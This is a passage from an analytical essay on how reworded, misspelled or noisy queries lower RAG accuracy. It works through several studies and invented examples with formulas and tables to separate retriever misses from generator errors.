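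| Source of the loss | Calculation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever finds the evidence less often | 0.12 × 0.60 | 7.2 |
| The generator makes worse use of the evidence | 0.48 × 0.03 | 1.4 |
| The generator does worse without the evidence | 0.52 × 0.03 | 1.6 |

Retrieval accounts for about 71% of this loss. A miss lowers accuracy more when the gap between u and m is larger. If the questions were about famous subjects and m were 0.70, the same 12-point fall in recall would lower accuracy by only 1.2 points. This is one reason a large fall in recall can produce a much smaller fall in accuracy.

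*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) simplifies the formula by setting m to zero, which assumes that a generator never answers correctly from the wrong passages. In the example, this would raise retrieval's share of the loss from 71% to 87%. The assumption may be reasonable for a system that must answer only from its passages, but it doesn't fit the 35–62% that Joren and colleagues measured.

### What the formula can get wrong

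The share of the loss assigned to retrieval can depend on the order of the steps. The order doesn't matter in the example, because u and m fall by the same amount and the gap between them stays at 0.60. If u instead falls to 0.65 and m stays at 0.20, the total loss is 14.4 points. Changing r first assigns 7.2 points, or 50%, to retrieval. Changing u first narrows the gap to 0.45, which assigns only 5.4 points, or 37.5%, to retrieval. Neither order is more correct, so a study can report both results or their average, which here is 6.3 points.

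A second problem is that the questions with evidence may be easier than the others. When Rayeed and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B without any pages, it chose the right disease for 65.7% of the facts found in the pages but only 32.0% of the facts missing from them. The gap between u and m therefore partly reflects how well known the facts are, and it can overstate how much the passage helps.

The same problem can hide changes in the generator. Suppose the retriever originally finds evidence for 60 questions out of 100, and the generator answers 30 of them with 95% accuracy and the other 30 with 65% accuracy, so u is 0.80. If a typo makes the retriever miss 12 of the harder questions, u rises to about 0.84 even though the generator has not changed. This rise could hide a slight decline in the generator. To avoid the problem, researchers can give the generator the same question with and without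 the evidence.

The retriever can also cause losses that appear in the other two terms. A changed query may replace harmless irrelevant passages with misleading ones, which lowers m. It may also surround the right passage with more distracting ones, which lowers u. Amiraz and colleagues found that more distracting passages reduce accuracy even when the right passage is in the prompt. The first term therefore covers only missing evidence, which is one of several ways a worse search can reduce accuracy.

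### Replacing passages at random

In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) left the questions unchanged but replaced each retrieved chunk of text with a random one, with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. The system answered 500 SQuAD questions with a small dense retriever, MiniLM, and a small generator, FLAN-T5-base. Hit@k is the share of questions for which at least one retrieved chunk comes from the right source paragraph. The scores are averages over four configurations.

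| Noise | Hit@k | Answer in the prompt | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.711 | 0.672 | 0.421 | 0.548 |
| 20% | 0.639 | 0.604 | 0.373 | 0.485 |
| 30% | 0.561 | 0.541 | 0.339 | 0.442 |

As noise rose from 10% to 30%, Hit@k fell by 15.0 points and F1 by 10.6, or about 0.7 points of F1 for each point of Hit@k. The replacement was random, so it did not favour easy or hard questions, which avoids the selection problem described above.

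Muthyam distinguishes three points at which the system can fail. A retrieval failure means that no chunk comes from the right paragraph. A packing failure means that the answer does not reach the prompt, for example because the text exceeds the length limit. A generation failure means that the answer is in the prompt but the output is wrong. As the paper calculates it, the packing failure rate also includes most retrieval failures, because an answer that the system never retrieves cannot reach the prompt either. Subtracting one rate from the next gives a rough breakdown without the overlap:

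| Noise | Retrieval failure | Packing failure | Generation failure | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.9% | 3.9% | 25.1% | 42.1% |
| 20% | 36.1% | 3.5% | 23.1% | 37.3% |
| 30% | 43.9% | 2.0% | 20.2% | 33.9% |

The breakdown is approximate because a short answer can appear by chance in a chunk from another paragraph, and because the generator may occasionally answer from memory. The breakdown shows fewer generation failures as noise increases because fewer answers reached the generator, so it had fewer chances to fail. If nearly all exact matches required the answer to be in the prompt, then at every noise level the generator succeeded on about 62–63% of the questions whose answers were there. Almost all of the added loss therefore came from answers that no longer reached the prompt.

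This is good evidence that missing passages cause wrong answers, but it doesn't show how much a typo lowers accuracy. Random chunks are usually off topic, whereas a misspelled query often retrieves related passages that lack the answer. The generator is also far weaker than current models and can probably answer few of the questions without the right passage, so each missed passage lowers its accuracy more.

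Better retrieval did not always improve this system's answers. With no added noise, retrieving five chunks instead of three raised Hit@k from 0.778 to 0.834 but lowered F1 from 0.540 to 0.426. Muthyam suggests that the longer text distracted the generator or exceeded its input limit. The second seems especially likely because the prompt places the question after the passages and the system cuts off inputs at 512 tokens, so long passages could cause part of the question to be lost.

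### Are generators robust to imperfect retrieval?

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. (The lead author is Shuyang Cao, not the Tianyu Cao of *Out of Style*.) They gave 11 models 1,500 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA, a set of questions that need information from several sources. The passages came from ordinary searches with BM25 and BGE, so they contained a natural mixture of useful and irrelevant text. The team used three measures:

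- **No-degradation rate:** how often the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it.
- **Retrieval size robustness:** how often the answer with a given number of passages is at least as good as with every smaller number tested, from 5 to 100.
- **Retrieval order robustness:** how little the result changes when the same passages appear in their original, reversed or random order.

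All the models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. But Mistral-Large did worse with retrieval on about 14% of the samples, which must be questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. If it could answer 60% of all the questions without retrieval, for example, retrieval would have spoiled nearly a quarter of those answers. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimate that preventing these failures would raise the model's accuracy by 12 points.

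Larger models sometimes had lower no-degradation rates than smaller ones. The team attributes this to the larger models' better memory, which gives them more correct answers to lose. A large model can therefore be less affected by a missed passage on average and still lose more answers to misleading passages.

These results do not contradict the random-replacement experiment, because the two studies compare retrieval with different things. Let c be the model's closed-book accuracy on the questions that the retriever misses. The cost of a miss has two parts:

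u − m = (u − c) + (c − m)

The first part is the lost help from the right passage, and the second is the harm from the wrong ones. If u, c and m are 0.80, 0.30 and 0.20, a miss lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points, 50 from lost help and 10 from distraction. The no-degradation rate reflects only the second part. If a model does not know an answer and the retriever misses the passage, the model is wrong both with and without retrieval, so the question counts as a success. A system can therefore have a high no-degradation rate and still lose much of its accuracy when a changed query makes the retriever miss.

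### Different passages for different paraphrases

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested whether models choose the same answer when a prompt is reworded. Its self-consistency score is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a prompt produce the same choice, and a question counts as consistent if it scores at least 0.8. With ten versions, a question passes if nine agree (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82) but fails if eight agree and the other two share a different answer (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

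In the study's retrieval experiments, the team paraphrased items from Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER, two tests of factual knowledge built from Wikipedia, and used BM25 to find passages. Retrieval increased the number of questions that the models consistently answered correctly. But on many questions that they had consistently answered wrongly, their answers now depended on the paraphrase. Paraphrases of these inconsistent questions were much more likely to retrieve different documents.

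Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the changes in retrieval create the inconsistency. This fits how BM25 works, since it matches words and a paraphrase changes them. But the evidence is a correlation, and a paraphrase that differs more from the original may change both the retrieved documents and how the model interprets the question. The team also did not check that its automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning, and it used only multiple-choice questions.

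The difference r − r′ is a net figure, so gains and losses offset each other. If a paraphrase makes the retriever lose the evidence for 10 questions out of 100 but find it for 8 others, recall falls by only 2 points, although 18 questions have gained or lost their evidence.

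## Does retrieval make answers more sensitive to wording than answering from memory?

Cao and colleagues gave the same models the same reworded PopQA questions with and without retrieved passages, and compared how much accuracy they lost. On average, the models lost 22.53% of their accuracy with retrieval and 10.78% without it. The team took this as evidence that the retrieval component is the primary vulnerability of a RAG system when the wording changes.

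The comparison is good evidence that retrieval makes answers more sensitive to wording. It is weaker evidence about where in the system the loss occurs, and it does not mean that people who misspell their questions would do better without retrieval.

### How the experiment worked

For each kind of change, Cao and colleagues drew 5,000 questions from each of four sets: PopQA, EntityQuestions, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. GPT-4o-mini wrote the informal, polite and hard-to-read versions, using three different prompts for each style. This gave 15,000 rewrites per style and question set, and the team averaged the results so that they would not depend on a single prompt. Typos and round-trip translation needed no prompt, so the team made only one version per question for each of these changes.

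Every rewrite had to pass an automatic test of its style as well as the similarity filter. A classifier had to give an informal rewrite a probability below 0.5 of being formal. A polite rewrite needed a combined probability above 0.5 of being "polite" or "somewhat polite". A hard-to-read rewrite had to score below 60 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which penalizes long sentences and long words:

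score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

"Where was FC Utrecht founded?" has five words and eight syllables, so it scores about 66. The rewrite "In what location was the establishment of FC Utrecht initiated?" has ten words and 21 syllables, and scores about 19.

Contriever or ModernBERT then retrieved five passages for each question, and nine models answered: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion. Each prompt included two solved examples, one with the original wording and one with the changed wording, to avoid favouring either.

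Comparing one kind of change with another is less reliable than comparing scores before and after the same change, because each kind was tested on a different sample of questions and some samples are easier. Before any rewriting, Contriever finds the answer for 70% of the PopQA questions in the informality sample but only 59% of those in the typo sample. Also, the manual check that rewritten questions kept their meaning covered EntityQuestions and Natural Questions but not PopQA, the dataset used for the main comparison.

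### What each kind of change cost

Round-trip translation harmed retrieval the most, lowering recall@5 by an average of 19.56% across both retrievers and all four question sets. Typos lowered it by 18.51%, informality by 16.7%, low readability by 13.9%, and politeness by 6.48%. The averages for informality and low readability are calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix.

The next table compares retrieval losses with answer losses for ModernBERT, averaged over the four question sets. The answer match column is also averaged over the nine models.

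| Change | Drop in recall@5 | Drop in answer match |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | 20.1% | 27.6% |
| Low readability | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| Typos | 14.8% | 12.6% |
| Informal tone | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| Politeness | 6.1% | 6.8% |

Cao and colleagues found an average drop in answer match of 16.52% across all their experiments. PopQA was the most sensitive dataset, with an average drop of 18.64% for ModernBERT. When GPT-5-mini judged the largest Qwen model's answers, the losses on PopQA ranged from 6.75% for politeness to 35.60% for round-trip translation, close to the losses in answer match. Exact match, which penalizes wordy answers, can give much larger losses. On informal PopQA questions, the same model's score fell by 59.33% on exact match and 10.68% on answer match.

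The low figures for politeness may partly reflect how GPT-4o-mini writes polite questions. When the team repeated part of the test on 500 PopQA questions with rewrites by Llama 3.1 70B, polite rewrites lowered answer match by 13.9%, informal ones by 11.9%, and hard-to-read ones by 25.6%. Rewording still hurt in every case, but the order of the milder changes was different.

Some of the largest percentage drops are small in absolute terms because they start from low scores. Contriever's recall on informal MS MARCO queries fell by 40.41%, but it started at only 0.25, so the loss was about 10 points. With the passages retrieved for those queries, answer match for Llama 3.1 70B fell by 33.38%, from 15.9% to 10.6%, or about 5 points. Cao and colleagues also report a drop in answer match of up to 38.86% for queries with grammatical errors, but the largest such drop in their tables for the basic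 system is about 35%, apart from one entry of 130.70% that comes from a wrong baseline. That entry concerns Natural Questions and does not affect the PopQA comparison.

### The same comparison in points

The drops of 22.53% and 10.78% are relative, and the two systems start from different scores, so the gap between the drops may not hold when they are measured in points.

The appendix lists every RAG score. The PopQA loss averages 19.5%, or about 10 points, across all five kinds of change and both retrievers. Leaving out politeness raises the average to 22.5%, almost exactly the published figure, so the published average probably covers only the other four kinds. On those four, average accuracy falls from about 53.1% to 41.5%, a loss of 11.6 points.

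Cao and colleagues plot the closed-book scores without listing them, but RAG also lost more in percentage points, whatever those scores were. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the closed-book relative drop of 10.78% is at most 10.78 points. The table shows the loss for three assumed closed-book scores, and the lead RAG would have before and after the rewording.

| Assumed closed-book accuracy | Closed-book loss | RAG's lead before | RAG's lead after |
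|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 points | 33.1 points | 23.7 points |
| 30% | 3.2 points | 23.1 points | 14.7 points |
| 40% | 4.3 points | 13.1 points | 5.8 points |

The difference between the systems is larger in points than in percentages. At a closed-book accuracy of 30%, RAG loses 3.6 times as many points as the closed-book system, although its percentage drop is only 2.1 times as large. A low starting score tends to inflate a percentage drop, and the closed-book system almost certainly starts lower. That percentages exaggerate is therefore a good objection to the 40.41% figure, but it does not weaken this comparison.

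RAG also remains more accurate after the change of wording, unless the models could answer more than about 46.5% of the original questions from memory. That seems unlikely for models of this size on PopQA, where GPT-3 answered only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. RAG's lead may be much smaller for some changes than for others, since its accuracy averages about 32.5% after round-trip translation.

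A system can therefore be more sensitive to rewording and still be the better choice. In the middle row of the table, rewording removes over a third of the benefit of retrieval, which is a serious loss, but the user is still better off with retrieval. A model that answered every question wrongly would lose no accuracy when questions were reworded, but it would not be robust in any useful sense.

### The two systems have different answers to lose

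A system can lose only answers it originally got right, and the answers a model gets right from memory are mostly well-known facts. These are probably also the answers least likely to become wrong when the question is reworded. A model may have read about Stephen King thousands of times, in formal articles and careless forum posts, with his books' titles spelled correctly and incorrectly. A little-known author may appear in only a handful of documents, so the model is likely to need a passage, and the retriever has to find it from a name that few texts contain.

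Suppose a model can answer 30 out of 100 questions from memory, and retrieval lets it answer another 25. Changing the wording makes the model fail on 3 of the 30, and makes the retriever miss the passages for 9 of the 25.

| | Correct before | Correct after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 30 | 27 | 10.0% |
| RAG | 55 | 43 | 21.8% |

These invented numbers give almost the same percentages as the experiment. In the example, retrieval makes none of the 30 known answers less stable, and all of the extra loss comes from questions the model could not answer without retrieval. The retriever is responsible for 9 of the 12 lost answers, so the example fits the claim that retrieval is the main weak point, but not the stronger claim that an answer becomes less reliable when a model looks it up than when it relies on memory.

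Retrieval may also make known answers less stable. Misleading passages can cause a model to abandon a correct answer, and a reworded question may bring up more of them. In that case RAG would lose some of the 30 answers that the closed-book model keeps. Averages over different sets of correct answers cannot separate these possibilities. A fairer test would use only questions that both systems answer correctly in the original wording, and count how many each gets wrong when the wording changes. PopQA also records how popular each subject is, so researchers could compare famous and obscure subjects separately. Cao and colleagues do not report either comparison.

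Round-trip translation may make the imbalance worse, because it can change names. A translation program has presumably been trained on famous names often enough to keep them unchanged, so it is likely to alter mainly obscure ones. Questions about obscure names are the ones that RAG can answer and the closed-book model cannot. If a name changes so much that the question is about someone else, neither the retriever nor the generator is at fault for a wrong answer. The hand check rejected only 5% of round-trip translations on EntityQuestions and 3.3% on Natural Questions, but it allowed small errors in names and left out PopQA. On PopQA, round-trip translation caused the largest loss of answer match, at 33.86% for ModernBERT.

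Excluding round-trip translation, the PopQA loss for RAG averages about 19% across typos, informality and low readability. Excluding it would also change the closed-book average, though not necessarily by the same proportion, because a corrupted name makes a fact harder to recall from memory too.

### Missed passages or misread passages?

Retrieval adds two ways for a reworded or misspelled question to produce a wrong answer. The search may miss the relevant passage, or the generator, which has to relate the question to five passages of text, may overlook the answer or take one from the wrong passage. If rewording or misspelling lowers accuracy more with retrieval than without it, either problem could be the cause.

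The informal rewrites provide the best evidence that the search is at fault. Cao and colleagues found barely any difference in closed-book accuracy between the original PopQA questions and the informal ones. With retrieval, informal rewording lowered accuracy by 11.9% for ModernBERT and 17.4% for Contriever. The models evidently understood informal questions well enough to answer them from memory, so misunderstanding is unlikely to have caused the drop. The retriever also found fewer answers, and the team concluded that its errors lead to errors in the generator.

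This evidence still does not rule out misreading of the passages. Finding an answer among five passages is a different task from recalling it, and a conversational question may make that task harder even when the model understands the question. The model may also answer a conversational question in a conversational style.

Missed passages probably don't fully explain the loss from round-trip translation. The table compares the losses, in points, with ModernBERT. Answer match is averaged over the nine models.

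| Questions | Change | Recall@5 lost | Answer match lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | Round-trip translation | 9.8 points | 12.3 points |
| Natural Questions | Round-trip translation | 12.2 points | 12.9 points |
| EntityQuestions | Typos | 7.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Natural Questions | Typos | 9.0 points | 4.9 points |

On EntityQuestions, the models' accuracy fell 2.5 points more than the retriever's recall. Recall is a net figure, so some of that gap could come from questions that lost a useful passage while others gained a useless one that happened to contain the answer. But it also seems likely that the generator fails to use some of the passages that the retriever does find. If translation turns "Michael Jack" into "Michael Jacques", the retriever may still find the page about Michael Jack, but the generator may reasonably treat it as a page about someone else.

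With typos, the models lost fewer answers than the retriever lost passages, so missed passages could account for all of the lost answers. But the generator may also have misread some questions whose passages were still retrieved. To separate the two causes, researchers need to keep the passages fixed while changing the question. Comparing RAG with closed-book answering doesn't separate them, because it changes both the passages and the task.

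### Do larger models reduce the loss?

All the models in the experiment received passages from the same searches, so comparing them shows how model size affects the outcome. The table gives the losses of the four Qwen 2.5 models on PopQA with ModernBERT, in points of answer match and, in brackets, as a share of the original score.

| Change | 3 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
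| Low readability | 10.6 (22.4%) | 10.3 (19.5%) | 9.4 (17.0%) | 9.1 (16.2%) |
| Typos | 10.4 (23.8%) | 11.2 (22.7%) | 10.3 (19.7%) | 10.2 (19.3%) |
| Round-trip translation | 14.4 (32.9%) | 16.9 (34.1%) | 17.8 (34.1%) | 17.9 (33.7%) |

Larger models lose less on hard-to-read questions, whether the loss is measured in points or as a percentage of the original score. With typos, the largest model loses almost as many points as the smallest. Its relative drop is smaller (19.3% versus 23.8%) mainly because it starts from a higher score. In this test, increasing model size mostly raised accuracy on clean and misspelled questions by similar amounts.

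Larger models lose more points when questions are reworded by round-trip translation. Cao and colleagues suggest that larger models attempt more precise reasoning, which changes in sentence structure disturb more. A simpler explanation is that larger models turn more of the good passages into correct answers, so they lose more when those passages are no longer retrieved. The retriever's recall fell by 18.6 points for every model, because the searches were the same. Before the rewording, the 72-billion-parameter model answered 53% of these questions correctly and the smallest model answered 44%.

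*FLUKE* (2026), which tests language models on a range of tasks, reports that larger models are more robust only to surface-level changes, which include altered letters. This agrees with the relative losses in the table, where larger models do better with typos but not with round-trip translation. It agrees less well with the losses in points.

When the retriever misses a passage, a larger generator can make up for it only if the fact is stored in its weights. This limits how much a larger generator can help on a dataset like PopQA, where many facts are obscure.

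### Typos also hurt models without retrieval

The closed-book loss of 10.78% is an average over kinds of change that had different effects. If the average covers four kinds and informality contributed almost nothing, the other three must have reduced performance by about 14% on average. The corresponding RAG figure, also without informality, is about 25%. Retrieval still adds to the loss, but the models are also quite sensitive to wording when they answer from memory.

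Perçin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and BioASQ, with five perturbed versions of each question. Typos were especially harmful when the models had no passages, causing large losses in performance. The models mostly recovered when they received only the correct passages, particularly when the typos affected just 10% of the words.

A likely reason is that the retrieved passage contains the correct spelling. A model that reads "Claiborme" in a question and "Claiborne" in a passage about a novel can work out that they are the same name. Without the passage, it has to recover the name from a few odd tokens before it can recall anything about the book.

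Combined with the PopQA result, this supports the view that retrieval is the weak point, even though the models suffered badly from typos with no retriever involved. Correct passages make a model less sensitive to typos than it is when answering from memory, but passages from a real search made the models in the other study more sensitive to rewording overall. If both results hold for the same questions, the added sensitivity comes from the search failing to return the correct passages, not from having passages in the prompt. This is a reasonable inference rather than a direct measurement, because the studies used different question sets and made their typos differently.

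Other changes affected the closed-book models less consistently. Perçin and colleagues found that ambiguous wording lowered accuracy across the question sets, while a more formal tone raised or lowered it depending on the model and the set. Redundant text did little harm on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and in some cases it improved the answers of Llama 3.1 8B. The added text may help the model recall relevant facts, such as the date of the Cannes festival when the question includes a description of the festival. On BioASQ, redundant text caused steep losses both with and without the correct passages. It can evidently make a biomedical question harder for the generator itself, so retrieval errors don't explain all of the loss in that field.

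A more recent test, which did not involve retrieval, found a much smaller effect of typos. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a paper about a software library that makes such changes in a standard way, previews results on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Realistic typos lowered accuracy by an average of 2.30 percentage points over 1,172 questions. Stretched words such as "isss" lowered it by 1.88 points and doubled spaces by 0.34. In one case, a model correctly chose "flexible" for "What best describes skin?" but chose "brittle" when the question became "Whaft best describeSS skin?"

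The 2.30-point loss cannot be used as the closed-book comparison for the losses on PopQA. The typos affected only the question, so the correctly spelled answer options still gave the model clues, much as a retrieved passage does. The questions also concern general science, where misspelling a word like "describes" barely affects the meaning. PopQA questions often depend on one rare name and have no answer options. Tran also does not name the models, and the full study has yet to appear.

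Other tests have found larger effects. Tran cites *Brittlebench*, a 2026 study in which changes that preserved the meaning lowered accuracy by up to 12%, and a single change reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. *FLUKE* found that fluent changes of syntax and style hurt models more than flipped letters did. That fits the large drop in performance after round-trip translation on PopQA, but not the finding that informal wording hardly affected closed-book answers. Style may have little effect on short questions about a single fact.

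### Changed answers that the averages miss

Lost accuracy also doesn't fully measure sensitivity, because rewording can turn wrong answers into right ones. Tran replaced words with others that people commonly confuse, such as "of" with "off". Average accuracy fell by only 0.85 points, or about ten of the 1,172 questions, yet around fifty answers changed on each model. For example, if all fifty switched between right and wrong, 30 correct answers lost and 20 gained would produce that net loss.

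The same could be true of the closed-book models on informal PopQA questions, and a user who asks a question once does not benefit from an improvement in someone else's answer. Retrieval could also change more or fewer individual answers than the 22.53% suggests. To measure this, researchers would have to compare the answers question by question. They would also have to ask each original question more than once, because Cao and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.5, which leaves enough randomness that some answers would change even without rewording.

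The nine models in the PopQA comparison all date from 2024. Newer models store more facts and may handle misspellings better, which would reduce both the closed-book loss and the harm from failing to retrieve a passage about a well-known subject. These improvements would help much less with questions about a company's internal documents or recent events. Models store little or nothing about these, so their closed-book accuracy starts near zero and can hardly fall. Comparing how much accuracy each method loses would therefore make answering from memory look stable on such questions, even though it would almost never give a correct answer.

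## How much of the lost accuracy comes from the retriever?

To tell whether the retriever missed a passage or the generator misused it, researchers can check whether answers go wrong on the same questions where retrieval gets worse. They can also intervene, for example by giving the generator a misspelled question with the passages retrieved for the correctly spelled one.

The results vary too much to give one percentage for RAG in general. In a test with misspelled film titles, nearly all of the added errors occurred where the retriever had missed the right record. In another test, giving every paraphrase of a question the same passages removed only about a third of the disagreement between answers.

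### Twelve systems and five kinds of change

Perçin and colleagues built twelve RAG systems by combining four retrievers (BGE, Contriever and their two versions of BM25) with three generators (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B). They tested 1,496 questions from Natural Questions, 1,494 from HotpotQA and 378 from BioASQ, and wrote five versions of each question for each of five changes: redundant text, formality, ambiguity and two rates of typos.

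The generator received the top five documents, each cut to 100 words. It always chose the most likely next token, so random variation between runs should have added little to the differences.

On Natural Questions, accuracy rose and fell with the retriever's recall. But on BioASQ with BGE or Contriever, redundant text and ambiguity in the questions reduced accuracy sharply even though recall changed little. To find out why, the team looked at which changes occurred on the same questions.

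### Which changes occur together?

For each changed question, Perçin and colleagues calculated how far the score had moved from the score on the original. They did this for the retriever (recall@5), for the generator without passages, for the generator with only gold passages, and for the complete system. They then correlated each of the first three differences with the fourth. The Pearson correlation between two sets of differences x and y is:

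r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y. The result is 1 if x and y rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

The table gives the correlations for BGE with Llama 3.1 8B. The third column shows BGE's average loss of recall@5, calculated from the scores in the paper.

| Questions | Change | Recall lost (points) | Retriever | Closed-book | Oracle |
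|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Redundant text | 9.5 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Natural Questions | Formal tone | 2.9 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Natural Questions | Ambiguity | 13.0 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Natural Questions | Typos, 10% | 14.6 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Natural Questions | Typos, 25% | 30.2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| BioASQ | Redundant text | 3.1 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| BioASQ | Formal tone | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
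| BioASQ | Ambiguity | 5.8 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| BioASQ | Typos, 10% | 5.6 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| BioASQ | Typos, 25% | 8.2 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

On Natural Questions, changes in the system's answers track changes in retrieval more closely than changes in either generator setting. On BioASQ, this is true only for typos. For redundant text and ambiguity, the system tends to fail on the questions that the generator gets wrong even with the correct passages.

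The paper's appendix gives the same correlations for all twelve systems, though not for HotpotQA. The next table shows in how many systems the retriever has the highest of the three correlations.

| Change | Natural Questions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant text | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Formal tone | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Ambiguity | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Typos, 10% | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
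| Typos, 25% | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The results for Natural Questions and for typos are therefore not specific to one system. The result for formal tone on BioASQ depends on the retriever. The oracle setting has the highest correlation only in the three systems that use BGE, while changes in retrieval have the highest correlation with any other retriever. All twelve systems answered the same questions, however, so their results are not independent.

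Some of the gaps could also be due to chance. With 378 questions, a correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.05, which is large enough that the difference between 0.15 and 0.04 may not be real. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.35 and 0.05 for redundant text.

### What a correlation of 0.40 means

The highest correlation in the first table is 0.40. Its square is 0.16, so a straight-line fit on the retriever's changes accounts for 16% of the variation in the system's changes from question to question. Neither 40% nor 16% is the share of the lost accuracy that the retriever causes.

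Suppose two systems each find the right passage for 100 questions and answer all of them correctly. Typos then make each system's retriever miss the passage for 20 of those questions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among the 20 questions without their passage | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong answers among the other 80 | 0 | 8 |
| Correlation between lost passages and lost answers | 0.41 | 0.42 |
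| Answers lost because of the retriever | 4 of 4 | about 8 of 18 |

In system A, the generator can answer most questions without the passage, so few of the retriever's misses cause errors, but those few account for all of the lost accuracy. In system B, one answer in ten is wrong even when the passage is still retrieved. About two of the 20 questions without their passage would presumably have failed for the same reason, so the retriever is responsible for about eight of the ten errors among those 20. The retriever's share of the lost accuracy is 100% in system A and about 44% in system B, even though the correlations are almost identical.

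The same problem appears in the real data. On Natural Questions, BGE's recall fell by 30.2 points when 25% of the words had typos and by 2.9 points when the tone was formal, yet the correlation was only 0.40 for typos, against 0.27 for formal tone. The formula subtracts the averages first, so the size of the average loss doesn't affect the result.

A correlation can also arise because one typo causes two separate problems. If a user misspells the only name in a question, the retriever may miss the passage, and the generator might have failed to recognize the name even with the passage. The other two columns provide a partial check. If this happened often, the complete system and the generator tested alone should tend to fail on the same questions. For typos in 25% of the words on Natural Questions, the correlation between their failures is only 0.16 when the generator has no passages and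 0.03 when it has gold passages. Typos that harm both components separately are therefore unlikely to explain most of the retriever's correlation of 0.40.

The correlations are good evidence that someone running a system like these on general factual questions should look at retrieval first, but they don't show how much accuracy a perfectly stable retriever would restore.

### Why the biomedical questions differ

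The retriever correlations for BGE on BioASQ are low partly because redundant text lowered BGE's recall by only 3.1 points, which left few lost passages that could coincide with lost answers. BM25 lost 20.2 points on the same questions, and its correlations are much higher, at 0.26 to 0.27 compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for BGE. Even with BM25, the oracle setting has a higher correlation than the retriever for Mistral and Qwen, and the retriever's is higher only for Llama.

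Cutting each document to 100 words may have weakened the link further. BioASQ's documents are abstracts of medical articles, which are often longer than that. If the answer is near the end of an abstract, retrieving the abstract counts as a success even though the answer is cut before it reaches the generator. BioASQ questions also often have several relevant articles, so losing one lowers recall but may leave the answer in the prompt.

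Scoring may also explain some of the lost accuracy. BioASQ includes yes-or-no questions, and answer match checks whether the output contains the word "yes" or "no". Given a long, padded version of such a question, the model may describe the evidence instead, which would count as a lost answer whether or not the retriever found the right passages. Perçin and colleagues do not separate the question types, so this is only a possibility.

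### Swapping the passages

Researchers can measure the retriever's share directly by searching with either the original or the misspelled question and then answering with either one, which gives four combinations. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Passages found with the original question | Passages found with the misspelled question |
|---|---|---|
| Generator reads the original question | 56% | 48% |
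| Generator reads the misspelled question | 53% | 44% |

The top left cell shows the ordinary system's accuracy without typos, and the bottom right cell shows its accuracy with typos, which is 12 points lower. The other two cells show accuracy with one component repaired. Using the passages retrieved for the original question raises accuracy on the misspelled question from 44% to 53%. Restoring the original wording in the prompt, but keeping the poorer passages retrieved for the misspelled question, raises it to 48%.

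These gains are 9 and 4 points, which add up to 13, one more than the total loss. As with the formula for overall accuracy, the split depends on the order of the steps. Restoring the passages is worth 9 points if the generator still reads the misspelled question, but 8 points if it reads the original. Averaging over the two orders gives:

retriever's share = ½ × [(53 − 44) + (56 − 48)] = 8.5 points

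generator's share = ½ × [(48 − 44) + (56 − 53)] = 3.5 points

The shares now add up to 12, with 71% for the retriever and 29% for the generator. In game theory this average is called the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result between contributors. The average can hide a large difference between the two orders, so a study should also report all four accuracies.

The swap avoids two weaknesses of that formula because it uses the same questions in every cell and attributes the harm from extra distracting passages to the search.

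The bottom left cell resembles a system that corrects the spelling for the search but leaves the user's text in the prompt, and the top right cell resembles one that corrects the spelling only after the search. The swap therefore indicates where correcting the spelling would help, assuming the correction is perfect.

The swap can wrongly attribute errors to the retriever. If a rewrite changes a name so much that the question is about someone else, the swap still counts it as a retrieval error when the retriever misses the passage that answers the original question.

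### Which passages to hold fixed

The oracle setting gives the generator the same gold passages for every wording of the question, rather than the passages retrieved for the original wording. It can therefore underestimate how much of the real system's lost accuracy comes from the generator.

A real retriever often misses the evidence even for a perfectly spelled question. BGE does so for roughly a third of the unchanged Natural Questions, and typos do more harm when a model has to answer from memory. Suppose misspelling the question in the prompt costs 2 points when the evidence is present and 8 points when it is missing. With evidence for 65% of the questions, the generator's loss is:

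0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × 8 = 4.1 points

The oracle setting would show only the 2 points. These figures are also invented, but the error should go in the same direction wherever correct passages make a model less sensitive to typos.

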